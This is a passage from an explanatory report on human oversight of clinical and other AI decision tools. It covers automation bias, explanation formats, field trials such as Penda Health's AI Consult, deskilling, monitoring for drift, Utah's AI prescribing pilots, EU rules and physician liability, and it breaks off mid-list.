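Showing people relevant information instead of a verdict avoids anchoring them on a wrong verdict, and it can tell them things they didn't know. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions. This supports the approach only indirectly, because the history contained new facts, while the predictions came from an X-ray the radiologists could already see.

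*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research showing that clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. It also cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others showing that people could become less likely to notice large errors when they saw how a model reached its prediction. It therefore seems better to show facts about the case than facts about the model's reasoning, though clinicians' readiness to accept findings doesn't show that their judgements were more accurate.

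When the tool is better than its users at combining the evidence, leaving out its verdict deprives them of a judgement that is probably better than their own. The choice of evidence can also imply a verdict. If the tool lists five results that suggest an infection and omits two that count against it, the doctor will probably reach the conclusion the tool would have given.

### Warnings on individual cases

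A tool can warn people which answers to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

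One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, together with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- **Red:** below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- **Orange:** above that accuracy but below 100 per cent.
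- **Green:** 100 per cent.

Physicians with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. If the whole 7.6-point gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points on average.

The trial cannot show which component worked, because everyone in the second group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The figure alone may have made physicians more suspicious of every recommendation. General suspicion does much less harm when half of the recommendations are wrong, as they were in this trial, than when a tool is nearly always right.

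The errors may also have been unusually easy for the models to detect. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, had written the recommendations, and it could detect an error that researchers had inserted into its text but miss one of its own. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from other companies but could still make some of the same mistakes. The light would then turn green even though the recommendation was wrong.

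Warnings also become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose a red light appears on 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 89 per cent of the red lights are justified. If only 5 per cent are wrong, the share falls to 30 per cent, and staff may start to ignore the lights, as they do other alarms that are often false.

### Fluent answers that are hard to check

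Language models can produce an explanation for any answer. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) warns that their output can seem fluent and convincing even when the reasoning is incomplete or the details of the case do not support it. A reader might be suspicious of a clumsy explanation, but a model can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one.

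The format of the answer may affect how people use it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

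| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right. They suggest that the list did badly because five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors stop considering others.

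The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the 12-point gain suggests. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often than those who saw only a diagnosis (91 to 94 per cent compared with 81 to 90 per cent), but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from persuasion.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning got better advice. They still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but seeing the reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. GPT-4 made only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and not always on the same cases. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

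The steps a model writes down may also differ from how it reached its answer. Checking them can reveal a false claim about the patient, but plausible steps do not prove that the conclusion is sound. A display can make checking easier by breaking the answer into short claims and linking each to its source. If the model writes that a patient's kidney function has fallen, the doctor should be able to open the two test results with one click. The link has to lead to the original record, because a model's summary may repeat the same mistake.

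### A checklist for choosing a display

1. **Decide which behaviour has to change.** If staff mostly ignore right advice, a display that raises adherence may be enough. If they mostly accept wrong advice, it will make matters worse.
2. **Time a check.** Give staff some of the tool's wrong answers and measure how long they take to find the error with and without the proposed explanation.
3. **Test the confidence score on past cases.** Calculate how often a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one. If the result is close to 50 per cent, leave the score out.
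4. **Calculate how many warnings will be true.** Use the tool's real error rate, and include errors that the tool made itself.
5. **Look for repeated evidence.** If two verdicts come from the same model or the same data, do not present them as independent confirmation.
6. **Compare displays on the same cases.** Assign staff to them at random and record separately how often they follow right and wrong advice.
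7. **If both rates rise, ask who was right in the extra cases.** More adherence helps only if the tool is right in most of the cases where staff would otherwise have overruled it, after weighting errors by their cost.

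## Testing the tool in use and monitoring it afterwards

A tool that does well on past cases can still fail in daily use, where staff are busy, records are incomplete and most cases are unremarkable. Testing should therefore start where errors cannot harm anyone and move gradually towards real decisions.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | How accurate the tool is on the organisation's own cases | How staff will use it |
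| Study with users | How staff respond to right and wrong advice | Whether they respond the same way at work |
| Silent run | How the tool performs on live data, and how many alarms it would raise | How staff would react to the alarms |
| Randomised trial | Whether using the tool changes decisions and outcomes | Rare harms, slow effects and later versions of the tool |
| Monitoring | Whether the results hold up over time | What would have happened without the tool, unless some work continues without it |

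### Getting each test right

Past cases should be recent and exclude any that the developer used for training. The tool should be given only the information that was available when the decision was due. A patient's complete file may contain a test that the doctor ordered because they already suspected the illness, and a tool that uses this test will look better than it is.

Studies with users need realistic error rates, because people who see many errors may become unusually suspicious of the tool. But if a tool is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a doctor who judges 100 cases sees only two errors. Including more doctors solves this, since fifty doctors with 100 cases each would see wrong advice 100 times in total. They should not all see the same two errors, because the study would then reveal little about how doctors respond to others.

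In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the tool processes live cases but nobody sees its output. This can expose missing data, slow responses and an unmanageable number of alarms before any of them affects a patient.

A randomised trial should usually assign the tool to whole units or members of staff rather than to individual cases. A nurse who has the tool for only some patients may apply what they learn from it to the others, which would hide part of its effect.

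### Why a test needs three arms

A full trial compares three groups, called arms: the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. Suppose they get 80, 88 and 84 per cent of cases right, respectively. Without the tool-alone arm, the trial would show that the tool raises people's accuracy by four percentage points, but not that the tool is more accurate on its own. Without the person-alone arm, it would show only that adding a person lowers the tool's accuracy by four points. If the trial left out the combined arm, a buyer would expect staff using the tool to get 88 per cent of cases right, when they would get 84.

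Many studies don't report how the AI performs alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 86 compared people with and without AI. Of these 86, 67 concerned diagnosis, and only 36 of the 67 also reported the AI's performance alone.

A silent run shows how people and the tool each perform alone on the same cases, before the tool has influenced anyone. In a trial, the tool can keep running silently for staff who don't have access to it. Silent running works well for diagnoses, which someone can check later. It cannot show how patients would have fared under treatments that the tool recommended but they didn't receive.

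### How computer-aided mammography disappointed

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, spread through American clinics before anyone knew whether it helped in ordinary practice. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

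The early evidence came largely from reader studies, in which radiologists judge a selected set of images. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. The set included 31 cancers found between screening rounds, after an apparently normal mammogram. With CAD, the radiologists identified these cancers in 42.1 per cent of readings, up from 32.2 per cent without it.

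The share of healthy women the radiologists would have recalled for more tests also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 per cent. These figures give a d-prime of 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The software made the radiologists more willing to recall women, but hardly any better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

Fenton and colleagues then studied CAD in ordinary practice. According to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. With CAD, 32 per cent more women had to return for tests and 20 per cent more had a biopsy, but early detection did not clearly improve.

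At the seven facilities, sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent and specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent. The d-prime was therefore 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it, much the same result as in the reader study. Calculating d-prime from the earlier figures would have given reason to doubt the software years before.

The reader study could not show how much work the false marks would cause. In its 120 cases, CAD made roughly 18 false marks for every mark on a cancer. NIH puts the figure at about 2,000 in the clinics, where cancers were far rarer. It also reports an estimate that each additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

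From 2003 to 2009, 271 American radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. The results weaken three objections that defenders of CAD could raise to the earlier findings: that only seven facilities had adopted it, that their radiologists were still learning to use it, and that most of the mammograms were on film.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
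| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without it, although they may have used it more often on difficult mammograms. Because CAD was not assigned at random, these figures cannot prove that it caused harm, but they are strong evidence against a large benefit. By then, CAD was costing the American health system more than $400 million a year.

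Today's AI is much more capable, and the MASAI trial found that it can help in real screening. Even so, a good result in a reader study cannot replace such a trial.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken a language-model tool called AI Consult through most of the sequence. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a specialist to consult. AI Consult checks their notes for errors during the visit, but the officer still makes every decision. A green tick means it found no problems, a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore, and a red alert is one the officer must read before continuing.

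The first version gave advice only when officers clicked a button. They used it in about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version checks each stage of the visit automatically.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this version in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave a random half of the officers at each clinic access to the tool and ran it silently for the rest. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

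| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These results leave out the first month, when treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. In the early weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the share was similar among officers who couldn't see the alerts. Without the silent run, Penda might have credited the tool with every problem that officers fixed on their own.

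Penda responded by coaching staff and showing officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the group without it. Penda's staff also watched officers at work and found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once, which testing before launch had not revealed.

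The error reductions are encouraging, but the doctors rated only the visit notes. A tool that asks for missing details will produce fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and their chance-adjusted agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

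Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) was a later, larger test of patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinical officers had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others.

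After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The true effect could plausibly range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23 per cent decrease that was not statistically significant. Readers may not realise that the decrease appears only after adjustment, and that slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure. Adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients but only 9 per cent of the other group's.

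As in the earlier study, the notes improved when officers had the tool. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and level of detail appropriate. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The trial makes a large benefit to patients unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By a rough calculation, a simple trial would need about 146,000 patients, half in each arm, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent.

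Most organisations could not run a trial of that size, but they can measure a more common outcome closely tied to the patient's health, such as whether a patient with a serious infection received the right drug. They should then make clear that they have shown better decisions, not better health.

### Losing the skill to work without the tool

A trial that lasts a few months may miss a gradual loss of skill among the people using the tool. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the remaining human part harder. The machine does the routine work, and people step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes the most skill, but people who rarely do the work lose practice. Experienced operators can rely for a while on what they learned before automation, but their successors may never learn it.

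Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants. The best-known medical evidence comes from Polish colonoscopy clinics, where doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors there then did some procedures with AI and some without.

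| Procedures | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in adenoma detection during unassisted procedures is unlikely to be chance, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused it. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Detection was lower with AI than it had been without AI three months earlier, which is odd because AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas. Either something else had changed at the centres, or the doctors had become worse at searching even with AI.

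The doctors were also very experienced, and three months is a short time for them to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI flagging things. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would introduce AI at different centres in random order and compare unassisted procedures at centres that already have it with those at centres still waiting.

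Some tools may teach their users instead. At Penda, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers who could see the alerts, and did not fall among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by taking the tool away from some officers for a few weeks and having doctors independently examine the same patients.

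### Reviewing overrides and acceptances

Software can record every recommendation and what the user did with it. The log becomes useful once someone establishes which recommendations and decisions were correct. In a hypothetical example, staff receive 1,000 recommendations in a month, accept 900 and override 100. Experts review all the overrides and a random tenth of the acceptances.

| | Reviewed | Staff were right | Staff were wrong | Estimated errors in the month |
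|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Acceptances | 90 | 87 | 3 | 30 |

A hospital that reviewed only the overrides would miss about 30 cases in which staff had accepted wrong advice. The estimate is rough, since three errors in a sample of 90 could mean anywhere from about 6 to 85 in the full 900, but several months of samples would narrow the range. The experts should judge each case before they see what the tool recommended and what the staff did. They also need a sample of cases in which the tool raised no alert, because omission errors occur there.

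Agweyu and colleagues carried out such a review of 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases in which officers fully followed the advice, the panel considered at least 521 of the other 805 choices unjustified, or 65 per cent.

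Under-reliance therefore seems to have been a bigger problem at Penda than automation bias. The panel may have judged some officers too harshly, though, because notes do not always record why a patient could not have a test or a drug.

### Planting test cases

Wrong advice from a good tool is rare, so an organisation may need months of logs to learn whether staff would catch it. It can find out sooner by planting cases with known answers, including some in which the tool's output is deliberately wrong. Airport security uses a similar method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

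Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. Each test needs a safeguard that reveals it before anyone acts on the false result. For example, a hospital could use old scans under invented names and remove them as soon as the radiologist signs the report.

Planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones and be few enough that staff don't become more suspicious than usual. With so few, the test gives only a rough estimate of how often staff catch errors. If they catch 30 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. An estimate this rough can reveal a serious problem in a department but is far too imprecise for ranking its members.

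### Working without the tool from time to time

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Regular unaided work preserves skill and lets the organisation measure it. If the organisation chooses the unaided cases at random, it can keep comparing how staff perform with and without the tool.

If the tool is better than the staff, patients whose doctors work unaided may receive worse care. The organisation can reduce this risk by having the tool check those cases after the doctor has recorded an answer.

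Detecting a loss of skill takes many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in adenoma detection from 28 to 22 per cent, a clinic would need about 800 unaided procedures in each period. A single doctor might take years to perform that many, so clinics may have to pool their results or use planted cases as well.

### Checking for drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases, the tool or its users that makes earlier test results unreliable. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to treat younger patients, a supplier may replace the model behind a product, or staff may check the tool's output less as they get used to it. Strong and colleagues list drift, misuse and changes in how much clinicians rely on AI among what monitoring has to detect.

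When a tool's output changes, rerunning it on a fixed set of old cases helps to find the cause. Suppose a tool that used to flag 5 per cent of scans now flags 8 per cent. The hospital reruns it on 500 old scans kept for this purpose. If the tool flags more of those than before, the tool has changed. If its results are the same, the new scans must differ in some way, perhaps because more patients are ill or a new scanner produces brighter images. With a language model, the hospital should first measure how much the answers vary from run to run, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation for an update.

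A tool can keep a steady alarm rate while flagging the wrong scans, so the hospital also has to check a random sample against the correct answers. It also has to check whether staff are accepting more of the tool's advice even though the advice has not become more accurate. The hospital should decide in advance which results would make it pause the tool or return it to a silent run, because people find it harder to switch off a tool once their work depends on it.

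### Staged review in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 reduces human review as cases accumulate. As Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the state has allowed a system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that it serves only adults, does not cover severe acne and can choose only from preapproved treatments for the skin. The review has three stages:

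1. **First 100 patients:** a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. **A second stage covering 500 patients:** the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. **After that:** a physician reviews a sample every week.

A human is in the loop only for the first 100 patients. After that, the physician can correct a mistake only once it has reached the patient, which is easier to defend for an acne cream than for a heart drug.

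These samples are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if they find none in 500.

Reviewers who check only a sample of cases find rare errors slowly. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot that lets AI renew existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10 per cent of those that follow. At the 10 per cent rate, an error that affects one prescription in 1,000 would turn up in the sample about once in every 10,000 prescriptions. Reviewers could find such errors sooner by also checking every case in which a patient complains, returns early or sends an unusual photograph.

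Critics object to the reduction in review itself. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that in pilots of this kind human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot, partly because patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Checking more prescriptions would not fully address that concern, because a prescription can look correct on file even when an examination would show that the patient needs something else. Following up some patients in person would test for this.

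Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases. If they saw each recommendation before forming their own view, anchoring may have raised that figure. Physicians in the pilot could test for this by choosing a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's recommendation.

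## Assigning responsibility for the final decision

A physician who approves an AI's prescription may later have to defend it in court. People who expect to be blamed for a decision may decide differently, so rules about responsibility affect how they use a tool as well as who is liable when something goes wrong.

### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must enable the people who oversee it to:

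- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output in any particular case
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

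These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment published in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

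Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can make exceptions for policing and border control. In Skitka's flight experiments, a second crew member did not reduce errors, but those pairs worked together. Two people who check separately may do better if neither knows the other's answer.

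### Why awareness is hard to enforce

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that a duty to make people aware of automation bias will achieve much. A provider could treat a warning in the manual as sufficient, while the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload.

Breaches would also be hard to prove. A single wrong approval rarely shows automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine working conditions and records, for instance to see whether someone approved files too quickly to have read them.

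Sometimes the right decision is unclear. In one example, a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider's fairness rule requires the women's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the men's, and here it is 75 per cent. The overseer still has to judge whether the selection was unfair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

The Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too much advice, which also harms those affected by the decisions.

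### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions include cases where the person consents or a contract requires such a decision, according to the National Law Review. An organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign every decision.

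The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for companies that produce automated scores to assign responsibility for decisions to their customers. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations, argued that it made no decisions because its customers decided what to do with the scores. The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

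Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a bank employee had real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore appoint a trained overseer, as the AI Act requires, and still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

As with the radiologists reading knee scans, frequent agreement with a score does not show that staff draw strongly on it. A bank can test for this by having loan officers judge a random sample of applications before they see the score. The Court did not prescribe such a test, but the results would be better evidence of the score's influence than a signature.

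### The case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they share two flaws. They assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although evidence suggests people often cannot. They also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because the promise of human oversight creates a false sense of security.

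In a hypothetical case, a benefits office buys software that flags many honest claims as fraud. A caseworker has to review 120 flagged files in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes, and approves most of the software's recommendations. When a newspaper reports the errors, the office replies that a human made every decision. The caseworker takes the blame, although the office chose the software and set the workload.

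Research on medicine suggests that people do assign blame in this way. In the Axios news article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

The evidence on how well people oversee tools is more mixed than Green's argument may suggest. People often miss a tool's errors, but in three of the seven medical studies described earlier, doctors using an AI did better than either the doctors or the AI alone. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that oversight works until someone has tested it, but not to assume that it can never work.

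### What review can still do

Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching errors, it lets people contest decisions. A woman who has lost her benefits needs someone who will listen to her, look at new evidence and reverse the decision if it was wrong. Reviewing her case is easier than finding rare errors among thousands of files, because she can point out the mistake. Appeals don't help people who never file them, so an office also needs to check a sample of uncontested decisions.

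Review can also make someone responsible for explaining the decision, and it can catch unusual cases like Meehl's broken leg. But officials can explain a decision only if they understand how it was reached, and they can spot unusual cases only if they have information that the software lacked. The caseworker with four minutes per file probably has neither that understanding nor that information.

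Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool. He did not propose removing people from the process. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could become the "gold standard", though they doubt that lawmakers would require such an expensive measure for every high-risk system. Planting test cases and reviewing decisions in which people accepted or overrode the tool's advice would provide some of the evidence at a lower cost, and regulators could start with the tools whose errors do the most harm.

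### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

The main study behind the Axios article appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer and the patient died.

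The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed, even though the radiologist made the same mistake every time. In the cancer case, 79 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they saw figures on the AI's errors.

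The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because an AI's correct finding is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen the bleed. But a radiologist who correctly dismisses 95 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one true one will appear in court only for the mistake, which is a good reason to tell jurors how often the AI's alarms are false.

The study may not predict real verdicts, since real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. According to Bettelheim, there are also few legal precedents. But the effect is large enough that a doctor or a hospital's lawyer could reasonably take it seriously.

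### Judgements about treatment

An older line of experiments concerns treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. It included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

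Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from one to seven how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

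The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Group | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Other dose, AI agreed | Other dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. It raised German physicians' ratings most when the doctor departed from standard care, by 0.76 points, while the difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. Among German adults, the AI's agreement made a detectable difference only for the standard dose.

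Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from using AI. Some legal scholars had feared that doctors would avoid useful AI advice because departing from standard care could make them liable. The results also suggest that rejecting AI advice can increase a doctor's risk of liability, even when the treatment is standard.

These ratings are weaker evidence about lawsuits than the mock verdicts are. Every average was above the scale's midpoint, so participants generally thought even the doctors who rejected the advice were fairly reasonable. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, although they had set these criteria in advance.

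### The incentive to defer

Suppose a missed bleed is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A radiologist should then order a scan whenever the chance of a bleed, given the AI's output, is above about 2 per cent.

Suppose the radiologist cares only about losing a lawsuit, and the chance of losing matches the mock verdicts. A radiologist who misses a bleed is about 1.3 times as likely to lose if the AI flagged it as without AI (73 per cent against 56 per cent), so the threshold falls to about 1.5 per cent. If the AI flagged nothing, the chance of losing is slightly lower than without AI (50 per cent against 56 per cent) and the threshold rises to about 2.2 per cent, though this difference in verdicts could be due to chance.

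The radiologist would order more scans when the AI raises an alarm and perhaps fewer when it does not. This behaviour resembles automation bias but comes from self-interest, so training people to recognise the bias would not remove it. The behaviour also undermines a common reason for keeping a person in the loop, to dismiss false alarms. Bernstein worries about such "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

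European and American pressures could therefore push in opposite directions, because the AI Act warns overseers against following a system too readily, while the mock jurors punished a radiologist for not following one.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, wants to change who is liable when clinical AI harms patients. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that its framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's proposals include protecting physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Organisations that require staff to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result, and AI companies would have to carry insurance and disclose performance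 data.

The AMA has an interest in protecting its members, but there is a good case for holding an organisation responsible for a tool it imposes. The protection for physicians needs careful wording. If "used as intended" covers a doctor who follows the tool but not one who overrules it for good reason, the law would strengthen the incentive to defer to the tool.

### What a fair assignment requires

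A person should answer for a final decision only if they had a real chance to make a different one. That requires four things:

- **Time:** if a proper check takes ten minutes, the caseworker with 120 files can check only 48 of them in a day. The office should reduce the workload or accept responsibility for the other 72.
- **Information:** the person needs the original evidence and the tool's error rates for recognisable types of case. The provider should answer for weaknesses it knew about and did not disclose.
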